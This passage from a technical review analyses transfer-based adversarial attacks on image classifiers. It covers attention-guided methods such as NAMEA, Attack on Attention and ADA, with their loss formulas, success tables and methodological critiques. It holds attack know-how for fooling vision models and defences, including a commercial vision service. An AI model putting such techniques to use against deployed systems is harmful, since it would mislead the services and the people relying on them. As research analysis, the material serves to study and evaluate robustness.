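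Some of the disagreement may come from the mapping method. When Jiang and colleagues switched to Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, ResNet-50's map did better on DeiT-S than DeiT-S's own map, scoring 0.749 against 0.664. DeiT-S's own map was slightly better on the reverse test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 mapping methods on eight models and found that rankings established on convolutional networks often don't hold on transformers. Grad-CAM also has no single standard form on a transformer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists versions that use different layers, tokens or attention heads, and these choices produce different maps.

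There is also some evidence of overlap in the models' early layers. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, compared these layers in a convolutional network and a transformer and found that both often respond to the same object parts and boundaries. They made the comparison visually and report no overlap score.

### Combining attended and unattended regions

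Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, assume much sharper disagreement. They computed Grad-CAM maps on ResNet-18 for 1,000 ImageNet images, replaced the high-scoring areas with random noise, and tested other models on the altered images. As they hid more of each image, accuracy fell by up to 30% on convolutional networks but by less than 10% on transformers. They conclude that transformers probably focus on the areas that convolutional networks ignore, and vice versa.

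The transformers may cope better with missing information. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a random half of each image left DeiT-S with 70% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 0.1%. Their own experiments also suggest this. They found small sets of patches that were enough for a confident prediction, then removed patches from these sets and counted how many of the reduced sets kept at least half of the model's original confidence. The average count per image was 297 for ResNet-50, 2,408 for DeiT-S and 7,268 for Swin-T.

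So a transformer could use the area ResNet-18 attends to and still classify images correctly when that area is hidden. This would also fit the cross-testing results. Zou and colleagues could check this by hiding random areas of the same size, or by hiding the areas a transformer attends to and testing convolutional networks.

Their attack, NAMEA, uses two small transformers and two convolutional networks as surrogates. It runs for ten iterations, each with three parts:

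1. NAMEA picks a surrogate, takes a gradient step on the whole image, and repeats this 16 times with changing surrogates. It keeps the last gradient, $g_w$.
2. It returns to the starting image and goes through the same surrogates again. This time it first replaces the area that each surrogate's Grad-CAM map scores above 0.6 with random noise. It keeps the last gradient, $g_u$.
3. It combines the two gradients and moves every pixel by a small step in the direction of the result's sign.

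The combined gradient is

$$g = g_w + \overline{M} \odot g_u$$

where the mask $\overline{M}$ is 0 in the last surrogate's attended area and 1 elsewhere. Suppose that this surrogate attends to the cat's face in the earlier toy image. The second part hides the face, so its gradient reflects how the body, grass and wall affect the prediction when the face provides no evidence. NAMEA then changes the face according to $g_w$ alone, and the other three patches according to both gradients.

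Zou and colleagues call the first part the attention step, but it applies no mask. NAMEA therefore perturbs the whole image, and the map only determines which pixels the second gradient can influence.

They tested NAMEA with a cap of 8/255 on nine transformers and eight convolutional networks. The table compares its average success rates, in per cent, with those of SMER, which is usually the strongest of the earlier attacks that use the same four surrogates. The last base attack adds random resizing to momentum.

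| Base attack | SMER, transformers | NAMEA, transformers | SMER, convolutional | NAMEA, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps (I-FGSM) | 32.6 | 46.7 | 38.7 | 51.0 |
| With momentum (MI-FGSM) | 48.4 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 63.2 |
| With momentum and resizing (DI-MI-FGSM) | 72.1 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 83.7 |

NAMEA's lead over SMER shrinks as the base attack gets stronger, but there are also fewer failures left to fix. In all six comparisons, NAMEA's failure rate is a fifth to a quarter lower than SMER's.

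### What do the unattended regions contribute?

Removing the unattended step lowered NAMEA's average success by 9.2 points, and removing the whole-image step lowered it by 7.4, so the version that used only unattended areas did 1.8 points better than the version that used the whole image. But the unattended step also rescales gradients inside the surrogates, which the whole-image step doesn't do. Removing the rescaling from the full attack lowered success by about 2 points, so it could explain the difference between the two versions.

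Both versions also compute half as many gradients as the full attack, so some of the 9.2 points may come from adding a second gradient, regardless of which region it comes from. The version restricted to unattended areas can still perturb most of the image over ten iterations, because the mask changes with the surrogate.

Zou and colleagues also varied the part of the image that the second step keeps. Unattended areas gave higher success rates than attended areas or random patches, but the comparison changed several things at once:

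- The two alternatives add the gradients without the mask. In a separate test, NAMEA's way of merging gradients beat simple averaging by about 2.7 points.
- According to the formulas, the attended-area version blanks out the rest of the image instead of filling it with noise. With I-FGSM, noise beat blank filling by about 2.7 points in NAMEA itself.
- The random patches measure 56 by 56 pixels, so each covers only about 6% of a standard 224-pixel image. The unattended area is probably much larger.

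Unattended areas might still do better in a fair comparison, because the first step already uses the attended ones. That result would suggest that a second view helps more when it differs from the first, but it wouldn't establish the stronger claim that unattended areas are better places to attack.

Zou and colleagues tried to rule out that NAMEA benefits simply from varied inputs. They replaced its masking with block shuffle and rotation (BSR), a method from Wang, He and colleagues that cuts the image into blocks, shuffles and rotates them, and averages the gradients over many such images. NAMEA did better than the BSR version, but that version also merged its gradients without the mask.

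Hiding important regions helped very little in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues described earlier, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives success rates in per cent for four attacks that all use momentum. The averages cover ResNet-50 itself, seven other standard models and five defences.

| Image used for the gradient | Average | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (MI-FGSM) | 38.3 | 14.5 |
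| Regions specific to the surrogate hidden (LPM) | 39.7 | 15.2 |
| Blocks hidden in turn, whatever they contain (MaskBlock) | 41.8 | 17.0 |
| Blocks shuffled and rotated (BSR) | 74.0 | 54.3 |

MaskBlock ignores how important each region is and still does slightly better than LPM, which searches for the regions to hide. BSR does far better than either without using a map to choose regions. These attacks may compute different numbers of gradients per step, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the transformation. But it shows that an attack can transfer from a convolutional surrogate to a transformer without using information about where either model attends.

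NAMEA also depends heavily on having a transformer among its surrogates. With I-FGSM as the base attack, it succeeded against transformers on 13.4% of images when all the surrogates were convolutional, compared with 46.7% for the usual mix of convolutional and transformer surrogates. If transformers relied on the areas that convolutional networks ignore, perturbing those areas should have closed more of this gap.

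### Planting the target class everywhere

A targeted attack has to create evidence for a wrong class, and the target model may be sensitive to that evidence in a different part of the image than the surrogate is. Zeng and colleagues argue that the regions supporting the true class tend to be similar across models, while those supporting the target class tend to differ. In their example, an attack on VGG-16 with "marmoset" as the target label concentrated on the lower part of a flower crown. ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map for "marmoset" peaked at the lower right of the same image, and the attack failed to transfer.

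The Everywhere attack perturbs many blocks of the image at once so that each produces the target label on its own. To do this, it feeds each block to the surrogate separately, with the rest of the image filled with the dataset's average colour. The next table gives targeted success rates, in per cent, for attacks computed on ResNet-50 with perturbations capped at 16 grey levels. Both versions use the same loss.

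| Target model | Ordinary attack | Everywhere attack |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 70.0 | 78.5 |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 61.9 | 69.3 |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 9.1 | 22.3 |
| Swin (transformer) | 13.4 | 28.8 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| PiT-B (transformer) | 6.0 | 13.4 |
| Visformer (transformer-based) | 16.0 | 32.2 |

The success rate at least doubled on all four transformers and more than doubled on Inception-v3, a convolutional network. So the attack helps most on models where transfer was poor to begin with, and these include both transformers and a convolutional network. When the target had to be the least likely label, the average success rate over the first three models and Swin rose from 25.8% to 36.1%.

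The attack also transferred better to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the target label appeared in the service's output for 11 of 100 images, up from 6. With a stronger base attack, the number rose from 26 to 47.

Whether disagreement between maps causes the failures is harder to establish. Zeng and colleagues measure coverage, the share of the target model's high-scoring area $A_v$ that lies inside the surrogate's area $A_s$:

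$$C = \frac{|A_v \cap A_s|}{|A_v|}$$

They compute both areas for the target label on attacked images. If the attack fails, the target model detects little evidence for that label. The map is still rescaled from 0 to 1, so weak, scattered evidence can look like a definite focus somewhere else. Low coverage may therefore be a result of the failed attack as well as a cause of it.

Coverage also rises by chance when the surrogate's area gets bigger. An area that fills half the image will, on average, cover half of a randomly placed one. Spreading the target over many blocks probably enlarges the surrogate's area, since the map in Zeng and colleagues' example gained several peaks. The increase in coverage reported earlier would be more informative if compared with the value expected by chance.

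### Noise away from the main object

An early attack worked without touching the main object. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) replaced a 42-by-42-pixel square, about 2% of the image, with visible noise. They placed the square near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the object, and optimised the noise to raise the target class's score and lower the score of whichever class currently ranked highest. They tested only white-box attacks on one convolutional network, Inception-v3.

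With a separate patch for each image and no limit on pixel values, the network output the target class in 91% of cases and some wrong class in 98%. Moving one of these patches by a single pixel brought back the original prediction. Karmon and colleagues then trained one patch for each of 14 target classes, using random images and positions, and put the patches in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. The network output the target class in 89% of cases with unlimited pixel values, and in 74.1% when the patch had to be a valid image.

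The network's gradients rarely showed where the patch was. Karmon and colleagues changed the attacked images step by step to undo the misclassification, then looked for the square where the changes were largest. When they ranked squares by their single largest change, the top square overlapped the patch in less than 1% of cases, compared with about 2.7% for a square placed at random. Ranking by total change gave about 5% for patches with valid pixel values, but less than 0.2% for patches with invalid ones.

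*LaVAN* shows that an attack can succeed from a region that contains none of the object, but it doesn't show that such a region is a better choice. Karmon and colleagues didn't compute an attention map of the clean image or try the same patch on the object. In later tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, a corner patch worked less well than a central one on ResNet-50.

Patches can also transfer between architectures. In *Vision Transformers*, patches designed for convolutional object detectors fooled transformer classifiers in 40.04% to 99.97% of cases, depending on the model. The study did not compare the patches with random noise, so some of these errors may come from covering part of the image.

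### When do attended regions help more?

Differences in the perturbation budget explain much of the apparent conflict with earlier sections, where targeting attended regions helped. NAMEA and the Everywhere attack limit the change to each pixel, which doesn't force the attacker to choose between regions. Patch-Fool limits the number of patches, so the attacker has to choose, and an attention map is more useful. An attacker who wants a small total change also has a reason to leave regions out. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that regional attacks can reduce the size of the perturbation and still transfer.

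The attacker's goal also matters. The cross-testing results suggest that models use much of the same evidence for the true class, which helps an untargeted attack. A map of the true class is much less useful for a targeted attack, as explained earlier.

But neither the budget nor the goal explains why the salient-crop attack of Xu, Li and colleagues favours the opposite regions from NAMEA. Both attacks perturb the whole image and use a region only as an extra view, and Xu, Li and colleagues found that salient crops worked about twice as well as non-salient ones even though their attack was targeted. Architecture may be part of the reason, since their surrogate and target were both convolutional, while NAMEA mixes architectures. However, they tested only one photograph, and NAMEA's comparison has the flaws described above, so the difference could also come from how the experiments were done.

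Results on vision-language models don't settle the role of architecture either. SAGA lost only 3 to 4 points when it used low-attention regions, which suggests that the attack would weaken only slightly if the surrogate's map didn't match the target. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model attend mainly to the image. It keeps working when the user changes the question, but transfers poorly to other models. The paper suggests another architecture may not preserve the attention pattern. But ordinary PGD, which doesn't try to control attention, also transferred poorly in the same test, so a mismatch in attention can't be the whole explanation.

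## What happens when the attack targets the attention map itself?

In Attack on Attention (AoA), Chen and colleagues put a relevance map into the loss and use the gradient to choose which pixels to change. Attention-Fool, described earlier, instead targets the attention scores inside a transformer. AoA perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled seven other networks 57% of the time on average, compared with 44% for perturbations made with an ordinary classification loss. But the relevance map depends on the class probabilities, so some of the gain may come from comparing classes in a new way rather than from moving attention.

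### Four losses

AoA computes a map $h(x, c)$ with one value for each colour value in the image $x$. The value shows how strongly that part of the image supports class $c$, and it is never negative. Call the sum of all the values $H_c$, the size of the map. Let $t$ be the true class, $s$ the class with the second-highest probability, and $x_0$ the original image. Chen and colleagues define four losses, which the attack tries to make as low as possible:

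- The suppress loss is $H_t$. Lowering it shrinks the true class's map.
- The distract loss is $-\left\lVert \dfrac{h(x,t)}{\max h(x,t)} - \dfrac{h(x_0,t)}{\max h(x_0,t)} \right\rVert_1$. Both maps have a peak of 1 after the division, so lowering this loss changes the map's shape.
- The boundary loss is $H_t - H_s$. Lowering it shrinks the true class's map relative to the runner-up's.
- The log-boundary loss is $\log H_t - \log H_s$, which compares the same two maps by their ratio.

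Suppose the four patches of the toy image have relevance 6, 2, 0 and 0 for "cat" and 1, 2, 1 and 0 for "dog", the runner-up. The map sizes are 8 and 4, so the boundary loss is 4 and the log-boundary loss is log 8 − log 4, or 0.69. If a perturbation shrinks the cat map to 5 and enlarges the dog map to 10, the two losses fall to −5 and −0.69.

The logarithm makes the loss independent of the maps' overall scale. If another network produced maps 100 times smaller, the boundary loss would also be 100 times smaller, while the log-boundary loss would stay the same. The logarithm also gives more weight to the weaker class. If the cat map is 8 and the dog map is 4, adding 1 to the dog map lowers the boundary loss by as much as taking 1 from the cat map, but the log-boundary loss falls by 0.22 in the first case and 0.13 in the second.

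The final AoA loss combines the log-boundary loss with the usual cross-entropy loss $L_{ce}$, which the attacker wants to raise:

$$L_{AoA} = L_{log} - \lambda L_{ce}, \qquad \lambda = 1000$$

### Where the changes fall

AoA changes the loss and leaves the rest of the attack alone. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $N$ the number of colour values in the image, each step is

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\!\left(x_k - \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_1 / N}\right)$$

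The average value moves by $\alpha = 2$ grey levels per step, and values with larger gradients move further. Clipping keeps every change within 25.5 grey levels. The attack stops when the root-mean-square change reaches 7, which takes about ten steps.

The formula has no mask, so AoA can change any pixel. It is therefore wrong to describe AoA as an attack that places its perturbation in attended regions. In the toy image, the grass has no relevance for "cat", but changing it could lower the loss by enlarging the dog map. AoA's results provide no evidence about whether attended regions are more sensitive than others.

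### Which losses transfer?

Chen and colleagues compared the losses on five random batches of 200 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The baselines were the cross-entropy loss, as in PGD, and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) hinge loss, which compares the true class's score with the highest score among the other classes. Attacks with every loss fooled ResNet-50 almost every time. The table gives percentage error rates on other networks. The averages also cover Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception.

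| Loss | DenseNet-121 | VGG19 | ResNet-152 | NASNet-Large | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 67.8 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 28.4 | 44.1 |
| Class margin (CW) | 66.6 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 28.8 | 44.5 |
| Suppress | 66.8 | 57.2 | 54.8 | 33.0 | 48.3 |
| Distract | 67.1 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 31.0 | 48.2 |
| Boundary | 50.2 | 49.8 | 44.0 | 21.7 | 37.8 |
| Log-boundary | 74.9 | 64.2 | 59.2 | 36.3 | 54.1 |
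| Log-boundary and cross-entropy (AoA) | 78.7 | 64.9 | 63.9 | 41.0 | 57.4 |

The log-boundary loss beats cross-entropy by 7 to 12 points on all seven networks. Chen and colleagues report a spread of about 2 to 5 points for most results. If this is the standard deviation across batches, each figure has a standard error of roughly 1 to 2 points. In that case, the log-boundary loss's 10-point lead on VGG19 is clearly real, but the suppress loss's 3-point lead could be due to chance. Adding cross-entropy gains only 0.7 points on VGG19, but it helps on all seven networks, by an average of 3 points.

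The boundary loss does worse than cross-entropy on every network, although it uses the same two maps as the log-boundary loss. Taking logarithms raises average transfer by 16 points, which is more than the gap between AoA and cross-entropy. How the loss combines the maps therefore matters at least as much as whether it uses them.

### Is the attention loss a margin loss?

A margin loss measures how far the true class's score is above the highest score of any other class. The log-boundary loss looks similar, and the way AoA computes its maps makes the two losses more alike.

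The maps come from Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. The method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that starts from the gradient of a class's probability. If $p_n$ is the probability of class $n$, the map for class $c$ starts with these values at the network's outputs:

$$R_n = \begin{cases} p_c(1-p_c) & \text{if } n = c \\ -p_c\,p_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

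The class being explained starts with positive relevance and the other classes start with negative relevance, so that the total is zero. The more likely another class is, the more it subtracts, which helps to remove other objects from the map. In one example from Iwana and colleagues, the map for "spider web" leaves out almost all of the spider. The last step sets negative pixel values to zero.

These rules determine what the size of a map can measure. The propagation is linear, so doubling the starting values doubles the map. It also spreads each starting value over the pixels without changing its sign or total. The positive relevance therefore adds up to $p_c(1-p_c)$, and the negative relevance cancels some of it wherever the two overlap. This gives

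$$H_c = p_c(1-p_c)\,D_c$$

where $D_c$ is the share of the class's relevance that survives the cancellation. It is 0 if the class and its rivals rely on the same pixels to the same degree, and 1 if they share no pixels. The log-boundary loss then splits into two terms:

$$L_{log} = \log\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{p_s(1-p_s)} + \log\frac{D_t}{D_s}$$

The first term depends only on the class probabilities. Like a margin, it is positive when the true class is more probable than the runner-up, zero when they tie and negative when the runner-up is more probable. The second term depends on where the relevance lies.

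For example, suppose every class has half of its relevance on pixels that all classes share and half on pixels of its own, so that $D$ is always 0.5. A perturbation changes the probabilities but leaves the relevant pixels where they were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cat, dog, all others | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Size of the cat map | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Size of the dog map | 0.080 | 0.125 |
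| Log-boundary loss | 0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ordinary margin, $\log(p_t/p_s)$ | 1.25 | −0.51 |

The log-boundary loss changes sign although no relevance has moved. An attack can therefore lower an "attention" loss just by changing the class probabilities.

But the first term, unlike an ordinary margin, shrinks when two classes hold nearly all the probability. With probabilities of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01, the ordinary margin is 1.37 and the first term is only 0.04. In a network with two classes, the two maps would always be the same size, and the log-boundary loss would be zero for every image.

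The first term also depends on the probabilities of the other wrong classes. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.99, the runner-up 0.005, and the remaining classes 0.005 in total. The first term is then 0.69. If the runner-up rises to 0.009 at the expense of the remaining classes, the term falls to 0.10, although the true class stays at 0.99. So when the network is confident, the loss mainly rewards raising one wrong class relative to the others.

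### What the baselines can and can't rule out

The CW baseline is the best evidence in Chen and colleagues' experiments against a simple margin explanation, because it compares the top two classes without an attention map and transfers no better than cross-entropy. Comparing those classes therefore isn't enough to produce AoA's gain. But the CW loss uses the ordinary difference between scores, and a hinge loss stops changing once the rival class leads by a chosen amount. The first term of the log-boundary loss does neither.

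A better control would optimise that first term alone, a log-ratio loss with no map, using the same steps and stopping rule. If it reached about 54% on average, the relevance map would be adding nothing, but if it stayed near 44%, the gain would have to come from the map. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

The distract loss divides each map by its peak, which cancels the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$, so changing the size of the map can't lower this loss. It still beats cross-entropy by 4 points on average, compared with 10 for the log-boundary loss. Changing the shape of the map therefore seems to help transfer a little.

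Even this result doesn't show that moving attention is the cause. The map's shape depends on the probabilities, which determine how much relevance each rival subtracts. It also depends on the activations in every layer, so an attack that changes the map's shape must disturb the network's internal features. Other attacks disturb those features directly, without a relevance map, and some transfer well. Comparing the distract loss with an equally large disturbance of random or irrelevant features would help separate the effect of moving attention from the effect of disturbing features.

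There are also signs that AoA's code scales its maps differently from the published formula. The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ is 0.25 when the true class has a probability of 0.5 but only 0.02 at 0.98, so the suppress loss, taken literally, would often push a confident network to become more confident. Yet Chen and colleagues report that it fooled ResNet-50 almost every time. They also gave cross-entropy a weight of 1,000 so that the two parts of the AoA loss would vary by similar amounts between images, which is a surprisingly large weight when both parts are logarithms. If the code uses a different scale, the split into two terms describes the attack only approximately.

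The distract loss has no useful gradient at first, because the attack starts from the original image, where the two maps are identical. A small random change to the image would solve this, but the published algorithm doesn't include one.

### Adding an attention term to an ordinary attack

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2020) also uses attention in the loss, but adds it to an ordinary attack. The added term was meant to keep the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely, by directing it at features that other architectures probably use too. According to Wang and colleagues, the term measures the difference between the Grad-CAM maps of the clean and attacked images. This makes it similar to the distract loss, except that the attack also keeps the classification loss.

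Wu and colleagues reported better results than earlier attacks on both the surrogate and other models. Later tests showed almost no benefit. *TransferAttack*, the software behind the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, includes results for many attacks computed on ResNet-18. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | ResNet-101 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small steps (I-FGSM) | 14.9 | 4.9 | 21.7 |
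| Attention term (Wu and colleagues) | 16.4 | 5.9 | 21.4 |
| Ten steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 42.9 | 17.2 | 42.5 |
| Rescaled class scores (Fuzziness-tuned) | 39.9 | 15.6 | 38.9 |
| Feature importance (FIA) | 31.0 | 10.2 | 35.3 |

The attack with the attention term performs almost the same as plain I-FGSM. Wang and colleagues normally add momentum to attacks that change the loss. If they did so here, the attention term cancelled the benefit of momentum; otherwise, it added at most 1.5 points. Their newer results, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, show the same pattern. On VGG-16, the attention attack succeeded on 35 to 36% of images, about as often as I-FGSM and far less often than the attack with momentum.

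The reimplementation may understate the method's performance, since a badly chosen weight could make the attention term ineffective. Still, the result fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' own conclusion that attention maps can serve as objectives for better transfer. The benchmark doesn't include AoA among its loss-based attacks, so it can't show whether AoA's gain would hold up better.

The Fuzziness-tuned attack indirectly tests the margin explanation. It rescales the network's confidences and class scores without using a map, and it did slightly worse than momentum alone on all three models. Rescaling scores therefore doesn't automatically improve transfer, although this attack's rescaling differs from the one implicit in AoA's maps.

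FIA estimates how much each feature inside the network matters by averaging gradients over many randomly masked copies of the image, then suppresses the important features. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports an average improvement of 9.5% over competing attacks. FIA does worse than momentum in the ResNet-18 results. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it does better than momentum on VGG-16 (71.2% against 57.9%) but slightly worse on ViT (12.6% against 14.5%).

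Refinements of FIA do much better. BFA, which tries to suppress features specific to the surrogate and strengthen those that other models use, reached 94.1% on VGG-16 and 52.7% on ViT. But MEF, which keeps the ordinary loss and looks for perturbations that still work after small further changes, reached 95.3% and 68.4%, so strong transfer doesn't require a measure of importance in the loss. We can't tell from these results which idea is better, because the attacks may need different amounts of computation.

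The block shuffle and rotation attack of Wang, He and colleagues is designed to make attention maps agree across models, but its loss doesn't include the maps. It reached a 96.8% success rate on VGG-16 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

### Disrupting attention in varied ways

Kim, Hong and Yoon (2022), in *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that attacks on attention fail to transfer to other models when they always disrupt it in the same way. Their Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA) trains a neural network to generate perturbations from an image and a random code $z$. Different codes give different perturbations of the same image, each capped at 16 grey levels.

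ADA multiplies each feature map in the surrogate's last convolutional layer by its Grad-CAM weight, but doesn't add the results into a single heat map. If $A(x)$ is this stack of weighted feature maps for the true class and $x_z$ the image attacked with code $z$, the generator learns to raise

$$L_{cls} + 10\,\lVert A(x_z) - A(x) \rVert_2 + 1000\,\frac{\lVert A(x_{z_1}) - A(x_{z_2}) \rVert}{\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert}$$

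The first term is the classification loss. The second rewards changing the attention features, and the third rewards changing them differently for two random codes $z_1$ and $z_2$.

Kim and colleagues also normalise each feature map so that the generator doesn't concentrate on the few with the largest values. They present this as the main difference between their attention loss and that of Wu and colleagues. The normalisation may also remove much of attention's influence on the loss. If it divides each weighted feature map by its own magnitude, the magnitude of the Grad-CAM weight cancels out, leaving only its sign. Important features then count no more than unimportant ones, and the loss becomes close to that of an ordinary feature attack.

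With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ADA fooled an ensemble of the other test models on 85.3% of images, compared with 77.6% for FIA and 61.8% for the VMI-FGSM attack described earlier. Across four surrogates, ADA led FIA on such ensembles by an average of 6.4 percentage points. But ADA's generator was trained on 10,000 images, while the competing attacks started afresh on each image and took ten steps, so training a generator could explain some of the lead.

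An ablation partly supports a role for the attention term. Transfer was generally best with a weight of 10. Lower weights reduced transfer to most models, and much higher ones reduced success on all of them, because the attack then did too little to change the prediction. However, Kim and colleagues kept the diversity term while they varied the attention weight. That term uses the same attention features, so even a weight of zero left attention in the objective.

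Comparing ADA with other generators removes one of these differences. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ADA had an average success rate of 44.1%, against 75.1% for LTP, a generator that learns to change a network's internal features as much as possible and uses no attention map. The gap was 10 points on VGG-16 (89.4% against 99.8%) and 35 points on ViT (18.1% against 53.5%). The two attacks differ in more than their losses, so we can't attribute the gap to attention, but ADA's lead over attacks without a generator doesn't extend to this simpler generator.

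## How are attacks on attention tested across many models?

AoA transferred to other networks better than attacks with ordinary losses did, with every surrogate that Chen and colleagues tried. But the choice of surrogate mattered more than the attention loss, and later benchmarks suggest that the result depends heavily on the attack's other components.

### AoA's test on other networks

Chen and colleagues used the five batches of 200 ImageNet images described earlier and skipped images that the victim model already misclassified. They stopped every attack at a root-mean-square change of 7 grey levels.

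This is a good design because no loss can do better just by changing the image more. It doesn't equalise computation, though, because at each step AoA computes two relevance maps and then a gradient through them, while PGD computes only the gradient of its loss.

The published spreads are standard deviations over the five batches, as the previous section assumed. For example, one entry is 99.9 ± 0.20%, which is what four batches at 100% and one at 99.5% (199 of 200 images) would give.

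The table averages the error rates, in per cent, over the seven networks other than the surrogate.

| Surrogate | PGD | AoA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.1 | 57.0 | 12.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.0 | 56.3 | 11.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.2 | 40.0 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 38.1 | 52.9 | 14.8 |
| VGG19 | 72.1 | 80.0 | 8.0 |

AoA did better than PGD on all 35 pairs of surrogate and target, so its advantage isn't limited to ResNet-50. But on average, PGD with VGG19 as the surrogate transferred better than AoA with any other surrogate. The averages cover slightly different targets for each surrogate, but the pattern also holds for NASNet-Large, which is a target in all of them. PGD raised NASNet-Large's error rate to 28.4% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and to 63.9% with VGG19, while AoA with ResNet-50 raised it to 39.6%.

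Chen and colleagues suggest that VGG19 may be a good surrogate because its heat maps are much clearer. This can't be the only reason, since PGD also transfers best from VGG19 and doesn't use heat maps.

### Combining AoA with other techniques

Because AoA changes only the loss, an attacker can combine it with techniques that change how the gradient is computed. The most useful in these tests was the scale-invariant method (SI), which averages gradients over several copies of the image with the pixel values divided by powers of two. "Scale" refers to brightness, not size. Two others combine momentum with either random resizing (MI-DI) or small shifts of the image (MI-TI).

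The next table gives error rates, in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Added technique | NASNet-Large, PGD | NASNet-Large, AoA | Average of seven, PGD | Average of seven, AoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 39.6 | 44.1 | 57.0 |
| MI-DI | 35.7 | 44.2 | 50.9 | 56.6 |
| MI-TI | 38.0 | 52.2 | 52.1 | 64.9 |
| SI | 38.6 | 57.9 | 58.0 | 71.8 |

SI, which averages over brightness and doesn't involve attention, improves PGD as much as replacing PGD's loss with AoA's does. The two improvements add up. When both attacks use SI, AoA's average lead over PGD is 13.8 points, slightly more than without SI, and on NASNet-Large the lead grows from 11 to 19 points. The attention loss must therefore contribute something that averaging over brightness doesn't.

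MI-DI improves PGD by 7 points but doesn't improve AoA, which cuts AoA's lead to less than 6 points. On DenseNet-121, it lowers AoA's error rate from 78.4% to 74.1%. Chen and colleagues also reduced the step size from 2 to 0.5 whenever they used momentum, so the resizing may not be the cause. Either way, the size of AoA's advantage depends on the attack it is added to, so its lead over plain PGD is a poor guide to its lead over a strong attack.

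### Defended networks

Chen and colleagues tested the SI versions of the attacks, still computed on ResNet-50, against two kinds of defence. One kind processes the image before classification, for instance with JPEG compression, or averages predictions over 100 noisy copies (random smoothing). The other, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked images. These are some of the error rates in per cent.

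| Target | SI with PGD | SI with AoA |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, no defence | 81.2 | 90.5 |
| DenseNet-121, JPEG compression | 65.1 | 81.0 |
| DenseNet-121, random smoothing | 60.0 | 63.4 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 31.5 | 53.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 26.1 | 44.0 |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained with feature denoising | 18.2 | 18.7 |

AoA's lead is largest, at 22 points, on the adversarially trained Inception-v3. This may be because such networks learn to resist the attacks they were trained on, which probably resemble PGD more than AoA. The choice of attack makes no difference on the ResNeXt, which has extra blocks that remove noise from its internal features.

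Some of the errors come from the defences themselves. Random smoothing raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception-v3 to 96.2% under both attacks. Its noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, about nine times the size of the perturbation, so the network probably fails on noisy images even without an attack. Testing each defence on clean images would show how much of the error the defence causes.

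The ResNeXt's error rate of 18% also raises a doubt about how the images were filtered. This network misclassifies 32.2% of the whole validation set without any attack, and 35.4% of the more strongly attacked images in DAmageNet. If an attack had flipped 18% of the images the network normally gets right, its overall error should have risen by about 12 points instead of 3. Most likely, the test excluded images that the surrogate misclassified but kept those that only the target got wrong. In that case, all the transfer rates above would be too high, because they would include mistakes that the target makes without any attack. The differences between attacks on the same target would still be valid.

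### DAmageNet

To make DAmageNet, Chen and colleagues ran AoA with SI against VGG19 on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. The files keep their original names, so anyone can look up the correct labels and test a network without running an attack. The average root-mean-square change per image is 7.23 grey levels.

The error rates of over 85% on the 13 undefended networks include the mistakes that the networks make on clean photographs, because this test skipped no images. The networks misclassify 18% to 39% of clean photographs. VGG19 isn't a fair test either, because the images were made to fool it.

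In the next table, the added error is the difference between the two error rates, in percentage points. The last column shows the added error divided by the network's clean accuracy, which is the share of that accuracy lost to the attack.

| Network | Clean error (%) | DAmageNet error (%) | Added error | Accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (the surrogate) | 38.60 | 99.99 | 61.4 | 100.0 |
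| VGG16 | 38.51 | 99.85 | 61.3 | 99.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 26.85 | 96.14 | 69.3 | 94.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 36.65 | 93.94 | 57.3 | 90.4 |
| Xception | 21.38 | 90.57 | 69.2 | 88.0 |
| NASNet-Large | 17.77 | 86.32 | 68.6 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 28.65 | 86.78 | 58.1 | 81.5 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 22.86 | 82.23 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
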